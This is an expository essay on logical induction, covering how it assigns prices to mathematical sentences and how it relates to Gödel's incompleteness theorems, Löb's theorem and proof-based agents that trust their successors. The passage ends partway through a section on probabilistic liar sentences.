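# Logical induction and the limits set by Gödel and Löb

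## Why proof and ordinary probability both fall short

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI, described it in *Logical Induction* (2016). The method is an algorithm that runs forever, each day giving sentences of a formal language a number between 0 and 1 and revising those numbers as a slower process proves theorems. Some sentences are plain arithmetic, and others concern the outputs of long computations or the algorithm's own probabilities.

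Probability theory is designed for uncertainty, but its laws don't allow uncertainty about mathematics. Mathematical statements can be proved in a formal theory, but Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb showed that no consistent theory containing basic arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true.

### Certainty about every digit of pi

Someone can know what program a computer is running without knowing what it will print. The output might depend on a coin toss they did not see, or on whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, which they have never worked out. They could work out the digit by thinking alone, but not the result of the coin toss. Garrabrant and colleagues call the doubt about the coin empirical uncertainty and the doubt about the digit logical uncertainty.

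Mathematicians routinely face logical uncertainty. The 2016 paper opens with the Riemann hypothesis, which has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed and which then had considerable evidence but no proof. A mathematician who assigned the hypothesis a 95% probability in 2016 was being reasonable, whatever the axioms of mathematics implied about it.

The laws of probability forbid such a judgement about any sentence that the axioms already settle. One of these laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A:

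if A ⇒ B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).

Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". If the digit is a 7, calculation can prove φ, and a provable sentence follows from anything, including "1+1=2". A coherent reasoner, meaning one that obeys the laws of probability, must therefore be as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to the negation of φ, so φ must have probability 0. Either way, the natural answer of about 10% is incoherent. Coherence requires the reasoner to already know everything that follows from what it knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues trace awareness of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

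The usual defence of the probability laws makes the problem worse. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti justified the laws by arguing that a reasoner who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that a bookie can build such a book by knowing a logical fact that the reasoner does not. Suppose the reasoner sells, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. A bookie who has calculated that it is a 7 can buy the ticket and make 90 cents without risk. By the classical standard, the reasoner was irrational only because it had not computed eighty-seven thousand digits.

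An obvious repair, similar to one Ian Hacking proposed in 1967, is to enforce the law only after someone has proved that A implies B. This removes the absurdity, but it doesn't help the reasoner choose a probability before the proof, which is when they need one. For example, the relaxed law gives no reason to assign 10% rather than 90% to the claim that a far-off digit of pi is 7.

It is also not enough to require that the probabilities eventually become correct. Suppose a program returns a single number on input 7. The claims "it returns 0" and "it returns 1" can't both be true, and a good reasoner should notice this and give them probabilities that sum to at most 1 well before the program finishes. A reasoner required only to be right eventually could assign 100% to both claims until the program finished.

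### What a theory cannot prove about itself

Waiting for a proof instead of assigning a probability works for a claim about a digit of pi, though it may take a long time. It doesn't work for sentences that can be neither proved nor disproved, because no proof will ever arrive to settle them.

The standard example of a formal theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), a set of axioms for the natural numbers together with rules of inference that a machine can check. Write PA ⊢ φ for "PA proves φ", and PA ⊬ φ for "PA does not prove φ". A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the sharper form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, is this:

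If PA is consistent, there is a sentence R such that PA ⊬ R and PA ⊬ ¬R.

Logicians call such a sentence independent of PA. The theorem applies to every consistent formal theory that contains enough elementary arithmetic, so adding R to the axioms produces a new theory that still has independent sentences.

Gödel's proof turns on a coding trick. A proof is a finite string of symbols, a number can encode it, and so "PA proves φ" is itself a sentence of arithmetic. Write □φ for that sentence. Gödel constructed a sentence G for which

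PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G.

Suppose PA proved G. PA can check any particular proof, so it would also prove □G. By the equivalence it would prove ¬□G as well, and it would be inconsistent. So a consistent PA does not prove G. (Ruling out a proof of ¬G takes a slightly stronger assumption, which Rosser removed by altering the sentence.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns against reading the theorem as a discovery of truths that no one can prove. Independence is always relative to a theory. The Gödel sentence G of Peano arithmetic (PA) is true if PA is consistent, and another theory can prove G trivially by taking it as an axiom. But a reasoner tied to PA will never decide G through more deduction, whereas enough deduction will always decide a given digit of pi.

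The second incompleteness theorem names a particular sentence that PA cannot reach. Let ⊥ stand for a plain contradiction such as 0=1. "PA is consistent" then becomes ¬□⊥, or Con(PA) for short:

If PA is consistent, then PA ⊬ Con(PA).

Löb's theorem, from 1955, grew out of a puzzle that the logician Leon Henkin had posed three years earlier about sentences equivalent to their own provability. It applies to every sentence φ:

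If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

If PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ is true", then PA already proves φ. Levine (2026) stresses in *Math for AI Safety* that the condition concerns what PA proves about itself, not what people outside PA believe about it.

The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* is short and uses three facts about □. If PA proves A, it also proves □A. PA proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B. PA also proves □A → □□A.

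1. Assume PA ⊢ □φ → φ.
2. Gödel's coding trick supplies a sentence ψ with PA ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).
3. Applying the first two facts to the left-to-right half of step 2 gives PA ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). The third fact supplies □□ψ whenever □ψ holds, so PA ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
4. With the assumption in step 1, this becomes PA ⊢ □ψ → φ.
5. The sentence in step 4 is the right-hand side of step 2, so PA ⊢ ψ. Hence PA ⊢ □ψ, and step 4 yields PA ⊢ φ.

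Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is Con(PA). Löb's theorem then becomes "if PA ⊢ Con(PA), then PA ⊢ ⊥", so a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem also reaches well beyond consistency. Anyone who relies on PA believes that what it proves is true. A single sentence of arithmetic cannot express that belief, because Alfred Tarski showed that a theory of this kind has no formula that picks out the true sentences of its own language. Logicians instead write it as a scheme with one instance for each sentence φ, and call it the reflection principle:

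□φ → φ.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ, so proving the conditional adds nothing. If PA is consistent, it leaves some sentences unproved, such as ⊥, and it cannot prove the conditional for any of them.

Even for claims about the digits of pi, Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot always prove that a claim is true if PA proves it. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 3, so that PA refutes "the digit is a 7". If PA is consistent, it cannot prove the conditional "if PA proves that the digit is a 7, then it is a 7", because by Löb's theorem it would then also prove the false claim that the digit is a 7.

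### Agents that act on proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to AI in their 2013 work on "tiling agents", agents that build successors resembling themselves. Such an agent might take an action only after proving in PA that the action is safe. It might then consider building a faster successor, or rewriting its own code to run faster, while keeping the same rule and axioms. It must first prove that doing so is safe.

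The direct way for an agent to justify trusting a successor is to reason that the successor will take an action only if it has proved the action safe, so the action will be safe. This inference uses the reflection principle, □φ → φ, where φ is "this action is safe". The agent needs the principle to hold for actions it has not yet examined, since it built the successor to handle those decisions. But Löb's theorem allows the inference only where the agent has already proved φ for itself, so the agent would have to check all the successor's choices in advance instead of delegating them.

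A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is sound, so the agent could approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms. Each successor would have to weaken the axioms again for the next, even though the agent set out to improve itself.

Löb's theorem is not always an obstacle. Levine describes two programs playing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both would do better by cooperating. Each program cooperates exactly when it can prove in PA that the other will. Let φ be "both cooperate". If φ is provable, each program can prove that the other will cooperate, so both do. PA can prove this implication, □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem it also proves φ. Here, a proof of φ makes φ true. The safety of an action is different, because proving that a bridge will stand does not make it stand.

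The successor problem is worrying only to the extent that we take seriously an agent that insists on proof, which people do not. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that human mathematicians usually trust their future reasoning fairly well, even though strong forms of self-trust are impossible within formal proof. This suggests looking for a kind of confidence, weaker than proof, that an agent could have in its own later conclusions.

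### A probability function that describes itself

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried this in the same year with Paul Christiano and Mihály Bárász. Their central claim, as presented in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), is that although a language cannot contain its own truth predicate, it can contain its own "subjective probability" function. They added a symbol P for probability to the language and looked for coherent probabilities that satisfy a softened reflection principle, for all rational numbers a and b:

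if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The reasoner is certain of its own probabilities to any degree of accuracy short of exactness, and this inexactness lets it avoid the liar paradox. Take a sentence λ equivalent to "P(λ) is less than 1/2". If λ's probability were below 1/2, the reasoner would be certain of that, and so certain of λ, which would make the probability 1, a contradiction. If it were above 1/2, the reasoner would be certain that λ is false, which would make the probability 0, again a contradiction. So the probability is exactly 1/2. The reasoner is sure that the value lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and gives even odds on whether it is below 1/2. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some assignment of probabilities meets all these conditions at once.

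The guarantee doesn't provide a way to compute the assignment, and no such way exists. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, a post presenting joint work with Sam Eisenstat, explains why. If a program could compute coherent probabilities over a theory like PA to any desired precision, we could run it on any sentence until its estimate ruled out either 0 or 1. Theorems have probability 1, so the estimate could only rule out 0 for them, and for refutable sentences it could only rule out 1. The program would then separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which computability theory shows no program can do. The post's construction needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop.

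The 2013 approach had a second weakness, closer to Gödel's result. The reasoner obeys the softened reflection principle but cannot believe that it does. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that no coherent assignment satisfying the principle can give positive probability to the statement that it is both coherent and satisfies the principle. The proof came out of an attempt to design a reasoner that would gain self-knowledge by repeatedly conditioning on its own reflection principle, which fails because a reasoner cannot condition on a statement to which it gives probability zero.

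Another problem arises from a sentence equivalent to "my probability is less than 1". By the reasoning used for the liar, its probability must be exactly 1. The reasoner is then certain that the value is below 1, but also that it is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on without end, which is true of no ordinary number. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every such assignment gives probability zero to the theories that describe the ordinary natural numbers. This defect looks milder than uncomputability, since the post traces it to a technical condition on how probabilities add up over infinitely many cases. Uncomputability is the more serious problem for anyone who hopes to describe a machine.

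Logical induction still has a reasoner assign probabilities to claims about its own probabilities, but it doesn't require those probabilities to be coherent at any finite time. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a computable sequence of prices for sentences that no efficient trading strategy can exploit. They prove that the prices become coherent in the limit and that such a reasoner comes to trust its later probabilities.

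Sceptics can dispute whether logical induction gets around the theorems of Gödel and Löb. Those theorems limit what a theory can prove, whereas a logical inductor assigns probabilities, so it could be argued that both theorems still hold and that logical induction addresses a different question. The practical value of the guarantees is also open to dispute, because they hold in the limit or after delays for which the known bounds are poor, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical. An AI system deciding whether to trust its successor has to decide by a deadline, and a theorem about unlimited time may not be relevant to that decision.

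## How a logical inductor sets its probabilities

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a betting market. A reasoner that gives a sentence probability 0.75 must buy or sell shares in it at 75 cents, and each share pays $1 if the sentence is true. A reasoner with poor probabilities then loses money. The method works because a bettor can sometimes profit from poor probabilities without knowing which sentences are true.

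### Shares, traders and exploitation

The market gets its settled facts from the deductive process, a computable procedure that releases a finite set of sentences Dₙ on each day n and never withdraws any, so D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner also publishes its prices each day, and Pₙ(φ) denotes the price of the sentence φ on day n.

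A truth assignment labels every sentence true or false. The theorems released by day n, Dₙ, leave many assignments open. An assignment is open if it makes everything in Dₙ true and respects "and", "or" and "not", even if it is inconsistent with PA. In the early days, an open assignment may make both "the digit is a 3" and "the digit is a 7" true, because Dₙ doesn't yet include the theorem that rules this out. The conditions are weak because a computer has to check them. A program can do this for any finite set of sentences, but no program can decide in general what is consistent with PA.

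A trader is a strategy that specifies how many shares to buy or sell on each day n, at any given prices. It is efficient if a program can write out the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. One simple trader compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ". If φ is 5 cents cheaper, the trader buys 0.05 shares of φ and sells 0.05 shares of "not not φ", which makes a small profit whatever φ means.

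Suppose the market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share daily. If the deductive process releases the theorem on day 20, the trader has never had more than $10 at risk, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day without end. The general definition is this:

A trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings, over all days n and all truth assignments not yet ruled out on day n, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

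Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever decide. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process releases "A or B", every open truth assignment makes at least one of the two sentences true, so the holdings are worth at least $10. A trader that could repeat this purchase indefinitely would exploit the market. The trader never collects the profit, since no proof will ever trigger a payment on either share. But the profit measures how far the prices of A and B are from being consistent, so the definition constrains the prices of independent sentences too.

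### A weaker Dutch book test

The logical induction criterion is now short:

A market is a logical inductor over a deductive process if no efficient trader exploits it relative to that process.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there is a computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

In the classical Dutch book argument, a reasoner fails if any bookie can guarantee a profit against it. The logical induction criterion considers only bettors that run in polynomial time, and it allows finite losses. Yuan's blog post *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) describes it as a weak "no Dutch book" condition: an efficient bookie can't win arbitrarily large sums without accepting arbitrarily large risks. Someone who has computed the 87,653rd digit of pi may still win 90 cents from a logical inductor, but no efficient strategy can keep winning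 this way forever with limited risk.

Limiting traders to polynomial time is partly a convenience. A narrower class of traders, such as those that run in linear time, would give an algorithm that needs less computation but misses more patterns. The criterion is better justified by how much follows from it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list twelve properties that philosophers and computer scientists have wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed logical inductors to have only two of these, computability and resistance to efficient bookies, and the other ten followed.

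### How the algorithm finds its prices

There are infinitely many efficient traders, and each reacts to prices that the algorithm has not yet set. The algorithm therefore merges all the traders into one and looks for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. Its three parts are called TradingFirm, Budgeter and MarketMaker.

TradingFirm uses a list of all the efficient traders. No program can reliably determine whether another program always runs in polynomial time, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial, and TradingFirm stops each program when the time allowed by its polynomial runs out. A program that has not produced a valid strategy by then makes no trade that day. Trader number k joins on day k, so TradingFirm simulates only finitely many traders on any day.

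Some of these traders risk large losses, which could outweigh the gains of the good ones. Budgeter prevents this by limiting each trader's losses to a fixed budget. Suppose a trader has a budget of $5 and has already lost $3 under some open truth assignment. If today's trade could lose $4 under that assignment, Budgeter halves the trade so that it can lose only the remaining $2. Once a trader's losses would reach the whole budget under some open assignment, Budgeter stops it permanently. It does not change the trades of any trader whose possible losses stay below the budget.

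Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a good trader needs, so TradingFirm includes a copy of each trader for every whole number of dollars. It multiplies the trades of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b). All the copies together can lose at most $2, because the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b is 2. Suppose that trader 3 exploits the market and, from the day it joins, never risks as much as $5. Its $5 copy has a weight of 1/256. When that trader has gained $1 million under some open assignment, the firm has gained at least $3,904 under the same assignment. So if any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm does too.

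MarketMaker then has to stop the firm. On day n it takes the firm's strategy and considers the following rule for adjusting the price of each sentence φ that the firm trades:

new price of φ = old price of φ + number of shares of φ the firm would buy at the old prices,

where sales count as negative purchases and the new price can't go below 0 or above 1. A list of prices for m sentences is a point in an m-dimensional cube, and the rule sends each point of the cube to another point in it. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one point where it is. At such a point the firm either doesn't trade φ, or buys it at $1, or sells it at $0. None of these can make a profit, whether φ is true or false.

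The fixed point may involve irrational prices, which MarketMaker can't output exactly, so it tries lists of rational prices until it finds a list at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n under every truth assignment. Prices close enough to the fixed point pass this test, so the search always ends. The firm's total gain over all days is therefore less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. This means the firm doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

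Suppose the market prices a sentence A at 0.3 and its negation at 0.5, and a trader buys (1 minus the sum of the two prices) shares of each. The prices sum to 0.8, so the trader buys 0.2 shares of each for 0.2 × 0.8 = $0.16. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the shares are worth $0.20 whichever one it is. If the prices summed to more than 1, the number of shares would be negative and the trader would sell, again at a sure profit. It stops trading only when the prices sum to exactly 1, such as at 0.4 and 0.6.

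This case also shows why MarketMaker searches for prices instead of repeatedly applying its adjustment rule. At prices of 0.3 and 0.5, the rule adds 0.2 to each, giving 0.5 and 0.7. At those prices the trader sells 0.2 shares of each, so the rule lowers them back to 0.3 and 0.5. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged, but applying the rule repeatedly may never reach them.

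Garrabrant and colleagues describe the result as a market in which the traders mostly trade with each other. MarketMaker uses no logic, and tests prices even against assignments that make A and "not A" both true. The released theorems enter the calculation through Budgeter, where they rule out the assignments under which a trader's bad bets would have paid off. The deductive process supplies only a stream of facts such as "number 92305 or number 19666 is true", and the algorithm needs no information about the subject of any sentence. This generality makes the reasons for any particular probability hard to see, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the updating mechanism is not very transparent.

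### Why trades must be continuous

Brouwer's theorem applies only if small changes in the prices produce small changes in the trades. Consider a trader that buys one share of φ whenever the price is below 0.6 and sells one share otherwise. At 0.59 it gains 41 cents if φ is true, and at 0.60 it gains 60 cents if φ is false. The trader has a chance of a substantial gain at every price, and if φ is a sentence about its own price, that gain could be certain. A continuous version moves gradually from buying one share at 0.59 to selling one at 0.61. At some price in between it makes no trade, and MarketMaker can choose that price.

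In effect, traders see the prices only to a limited precision. The 2013 work on self-describing probabilities relied on a similar inexactness.

Several of these ideas are older than logical induction. In 1964, Haim Gaifman worked out what it means for probabilities on logical sentences to be coherent, and Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that combines all computable hypotheses and gives simpler ones more weight, though no program can carry it out. In 2012, Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock used a betting market as a learning algorithm. The closest method to MarketMaker is "defensive forecasting", which Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced in 2005. Their forecaster also faces an opponent with a continuous betting strategy, and chooses each probability so that the opponent can't profit.

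Garrabrant and colleagues extended the market idea to every sentence of a formal language. Each of Solomonoff's hypotheses has to predict the data, but a trader in this market may use only one rule, such as that the prices of A and "not A" should sum to 1. Thousands of these narrow strategies can together correct a set of prices that none of them could have produced alone.

### Prices that settle down

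One can prove that a logical inductor has a good property by describing an efficient trader that would exploit the market if the property failed. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the property holds.

Suppose the price of φ never settles, for example because it falls below 0.4 and rises above 0.6 infinitely often. A trader can buy a share whenever the price is low and sell it when the price is high, earning at least 20 cents per swing without predicting when the next swing will come. The full proof replaces the sharp thresholds with gradual ones and limits the trader to one share at a time. Without that limit, it might buy 10 shares before the first rise, 100 before the second and 1,000 before the third. Each batch would make a profit, but the possible losses along the way would be unbounded, so this would not count as exploitation. With the limit, the trader would exploit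 the market, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out, so the price of every sentence must converge.

The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability. Gaifman's work reduces this to three conditions:

1. Theorems have probability 1.
2. Refutable sentences have probability 0.
3. If PA proves that A and B are not both true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their separate probabilities.

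If a theorem's price settled at 0.9, a trader could wait for its release and then buy a share every day, for a sure profit of 10 cents each. A trader could also profit by selling shares of a refutable sentence whose price stayed above 0. For the third condition, suppose A and B each settle at 0.3 and "A or B" settles at 0.5. Each day, a trader can sell one share each of A and B for a total of 60 cents and buy a share of "A or B" for 50 cents. The payouts cancel out whichever sentence is true, so the trader keeps 10 cents a day.

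In the limit, then, only independent sentences remain uncertain. Yuan describes coherent probabilities over PA as uncertainty about which of the many structures that satisfy its axioms is the true system of natural numbers. A program computes each day's prices but can't determine in general how close they are to their limits, so convergence to coherent probabilities is consistent with the earlier result that no program can compute them.

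### Believing theorems before their proofs arrive

A logical inductor often gives high probability to a sentence provable in PA before a proof has been found. Being right only in the limit about what PA proves is easy, since a program could do it by giving every sentence probability 0 and changing that to 1 on finding a proof.

Take a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although PA can't prove this as a general law. For each particular n, PA can prove "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" by running the program to the end, which may take an enormous number of steps. Writing the sentence down takes almost no time. These sentences form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and for every such sequence Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

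Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n grows.

"Logical Induction" calls this property provability induction. If it failed, the price of φₙ on day n would fall below some fixed level, say 0.9, infinitely often. A trader could buy one share when this happens, wait until the deductive process settles the sentence, make at least 10 cents, and then look for the next cheap share. The waits may grow longer, but the trader has unlimited time and never holds more than one unsettled share, so it would exploit the market.

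This argument holds however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues give an extreme example using any computable function f, however fast it grows. For each n, Gödel's coding trick can be used to construct a sentence G(n) that PA proves equivalent to "G(n) has no proof of f(n) characters or fewer". If PA is consistent, no such short proof exists. This can be proved in PA by checking every string of up to f(n) characters, so G(n) is a theorem, but its shortest proof has more than f(n) characters. For large enough n, a logical inductor still gives G(n) a probability near 1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might begin to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new claims without proof after verifying enough of his earlier ones.

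A reasoner that believed everything would also pass this test, but it would fail the second half of the theorem, which requires the prices of an efficiently computable sequence of refutable sentences to approach 0. A related result covers sets of sentences of which exactly one is true, such as "the program outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2". The sum of their prices on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even while nobody can tell which of them is true. A logical inductor therefore can't keep giving full confidence to two incompatible outputs until the program finishes.

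Sometimes no efficient method can tell the true sentences in a sequence from the false ones. Suppose the nth sentence states that a certain digit of pi is a 7, and the digit's position grows so fast with n that no one can compute the digit by day n. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 10% if, for every efficient rule that picks out infinitely many of its sentences, 10% of the sentences picked are true in the long run. These rules include ones that respond continuously to the market's prices. If the sequence is pseudorandom in this sense, the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to 10 cents, a probability of 10%. If the price kept falling to 6 cents, a trader could buy each time and make an average profit of 4 cents a share, because one share in ten would pay $1. If it kept rising above 10 cents, the trader could profit by selling. Provability induction is the special case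 in which the frequency is 100%.

This is the natural answer that the laws of probability ruled out, but it depends on the assumption that pi's digits are pseudorandom. Yuan pointed out in 2016 that nobody had proved even that the ten digits appear equally often in the long run, and pseudorandomness is a stronger condition. If an efficient method for predicting the digits exists, some trader uses it, and the prices will eventually reflect its better predictions. The theorem also concerns a whole sequence of digits, so it doesn't determine what price a logical inductor will give, on any particular day, to the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7.

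## Whether logical induction gets around Gödel and Löb

A logical inductor over PA assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences that PA can neither prove nor disprove and sentences about the inductor's own probabilities. Whether this gets around Gödel's and Löb's theorems depends partly on what one takes the theorems to forbid.

Defenders argue that the theorems limit proof but leave room for well-founded confidence short of certainty. The Bayesian Investor Blog (2016), in *Logical Induction*, makes the strongest claim, that we can "evade" incompleteness and the liar paradox if we expect only to be very confident of logical facts. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on logical induction, concludes more modestly in his slides on the work that introspection and self-trust "need not lead to mathematical paradoxes". *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025)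 credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013, before the algorithm existed, that Löb's obstacle to proof-based agents doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although Armstrong didn't prove that such agents would approve successors like themselves.

The best support for this view comes from how human mathematicians reason. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that they seem to have no more trouble with mathematical uncertainty than with ordinary uncertainty. They can't prove PA consistent within PA, yet they rely on PA, and a theory of good reasoning should allow for that.

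Sceptics reply that every limit still stands and that logical induction merely answers a different question, since a price of 97 cents is not a proof. In *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, Majumdar (2026) makes a similar general argument that if a generative model's reasoning amounts to a sufficiently expressive formal theory, the theorems of Rosser, Tarski and Löb leave some logical tasks unsolved however far the model expands. Garrabrant and colleagues raise two similar objections to their own results.

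### Sentences that PA never settles

Write P∞(φ) for the limit of the daily prices of φ. The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call non-dogmatism is this:

If PA ⊬ φ, then P∞(φ) < 1. If PA ⊬ ¬φ, then P∞(φ) > 0.

An independent sentence φ meets both conditions, so its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. The price can't converge to 0, because a trader with one dollar could then exploit the market. The trader spends up to 50 cents on a share of φ once the price is below 1/2, up to 25 cents on a second share once the price is below 1/4, up to 12.5 cents on a third once it is below 1/8, and so on. PA doesn't refute φ, so on every day some open truth assignment makes φ true, and under that assignment each share is worth $1. If the price converged to 0, the trader would keep buying shares forever, and its possible gains would grow without limit while it never spent more than its dollar.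 The price can't converge to 1 for the same reason, with a trader that sells shares instead of buying them.

These intermediate prices obey the laws of probability in the limit. They can also be updated to take account of a new axiom R. The new price of each sentence A is the price of "A and R" divided by the price of R, capped at 1. These new prices are those of a logical inductor over PA with R added.

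A sceptic can point out that none of this decides φ. In the limit, theorems have price 1, and by non-dogmatism nothing else does:

P∞(φ) = 1 exactly when PA ⊢ φ.

The inductor becomes certain only of the theorems of PA, so Gödel's first incompleteness theorem still applies to the sentences it is certain of. A trader who bought a thousand shares in a sentence that PA doesn't prove would never collect on them.

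Non-dogmatism also holds only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor remains one even if all its prices on day 23 are changed to 0. An inductor's prices on any particular day may therefore express complete certainty in something false.

### Whether PA is consistent

Con(PA) is an independent sentence if PA is consistent and proves nothing false, so its limiting price falls strictly between 0 and 1. The inductor does much better on bounded versions of the claim. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and let Con(PA, f(n)) be the sentence "no proof of a contradiction from PA has f(n) or fewer symbols". If PA is consistent, then

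Pₙ(Con(PA, f(n))) → 1 as n grows.

PA can prove each of these sentences by checking every string of up to f(n) symbols, so provability induction applies.

The inductor can approach certainty about every bounded claim and stay unsure of the general one because the ordinary numbers aren't the only structure that satisfies PA's axioms. PA can't refute "some number encodes a proof of a contradiction", so some structure satisfies both PA's axioms and this sentence. The number can't be an ordinary one, because PA rules those out one at a time. It comes after all of them and is called non-standard. Nobody could write down the "proof" it encodes. But the deductive process never releases a theorem that excludes such a number, so the inductor leaves some probability on structures that contain one. In those structures, every consistency claim with an ordinary bound is true and Con(PA) is false.

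Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the bounded result is unimpressive on its own, since a program could get it by treating every theory as consistent until someone finds a contradiction. A logical inductor can do better on inconsistent theories. Given an efficiently computable sequence of them, its day-n price for "the nth theory is inconsistent" tends to 1, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long for anyone to have found by then. Its prices for bounded consistency claims about theories stronger than PA, such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, also tend to 1, provided those theories are consistent.

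"Logical Induction" also states the sceptic's objection and calls it "precisely correct". The objection is that its theorem concerns computations that search for a contradiction, not the consistency of the Peano axioms (PA). Gödel's second theorem never ruled out the bounded claims, all of which PA proves, and the inductor's advantage is that it accepts them sooner than PA can prove them. A defender can answer that people only use proofs of some finite length, so the bounded claims cover every proof that anyone will rely on. This is a good reason to value the result, but it isn't a way past Gödel's theorem. The probability that the inductor assigns to Con(PA) in the limit need not even be high.

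The same pattern appears with Alan Turing's halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. A logical inductor's prices nevertheless behave as follows, for efficiently computable sequences of programs:

| The nth program | Sentence | Price on day n |
|---|---|---|
| Halts | "It halts" | Tends to 1 |
| Provably never halts | "It halts" | Tends to 0 |
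| Never halts, perhaps unprovably | "It halts within f(n) steps" | Tends to 0, for any computable f |

If a program runs forever but PA can't prove it, the probability that the inductor assigns to "it halts" converges to a value above 0. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in PA, because proving that it runs forever would amount to proving PA consistent. The inductor learns to expect that such a program will run for a very long time, but some programs that eventually halt also take that long, so this expectation doesn't distinguish programs that halt from those that don't. Logical induction therefore doesn't get around Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable. The inductor does learn to make good forecasts for any family of programs that can be listed efficiently and whose behaviour PA can settle.

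### A limit on probabilities themselves

A reasoner might hope to become certain of Con(PA) by induction from its instances. Con(PA) is the universal claim that no string of symbols is a proof of a contradiction from PA. A program can check any given string, and no check so far has found such a proof. Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a good reasoner's probability for a true universal claim should approach 1 as the reasoner sees more instances of it.

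A result that Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 implies that no computable method can be non-dogmatic, weakly coherent, and certain in the limit of every true universal claim. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), a computable method that converges to certainty on true universal claims and has some plausible coherence properties must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true claims of the next level of complexity. Those claims have the form "for every x there is a y such that …", as does the claim that beyond every number there is a pair of twin primes.

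A short argument shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose a method has all three properties.

1. Take a false claim of the form "for every x there is a y". Some particular x has no suitable y.
2. "This x has no suitable y" is a true universal claim, so its limiting probability is 1.
3. It contradicts the original claim, which by coherence must have limiting probability 0.
4. A true claim of the same form has positive limiting probability, because the method is non-dogmatic.

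The limiting probability would then be positive for exactly the true claims. But a claim has a positive limit exactly when its daily prices eventually stay above some fixed positive number, and computability theory shows that no computable sequence of prices can do this for exactly the true claims of this form.

Logical inductors keep non-dogmatism and coherence in the limit, but give up certainty about true universal claims. A method that Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed in 2013 keeps that certainty but has no computable approximation. A defender of logical induction can fairly cite Sawin and Demski's theorem to excuse the inductor's doubts about Con(PA), since any computable method has to give up at least one of these properties. But the theorem also weakens the claim that incompleteness is only about proof, because it sets a limit on graded belief that does not involve proof and comes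 from the same source as Gödel's and Turing's theorems.

### Sentences about their own price

Garrabrant and colleagues discuss a second objection to their own work, which is that the heart of Gödel's and Turing's arguments is self-reference, and good predictions about ordinary programs don't touch it. So they test the inductor on probabilistic liar sentences. For each day n, Gödel's coding trick supplies a sentence χₙ for which

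PA ⊢ χₙ ↔ (Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.8).

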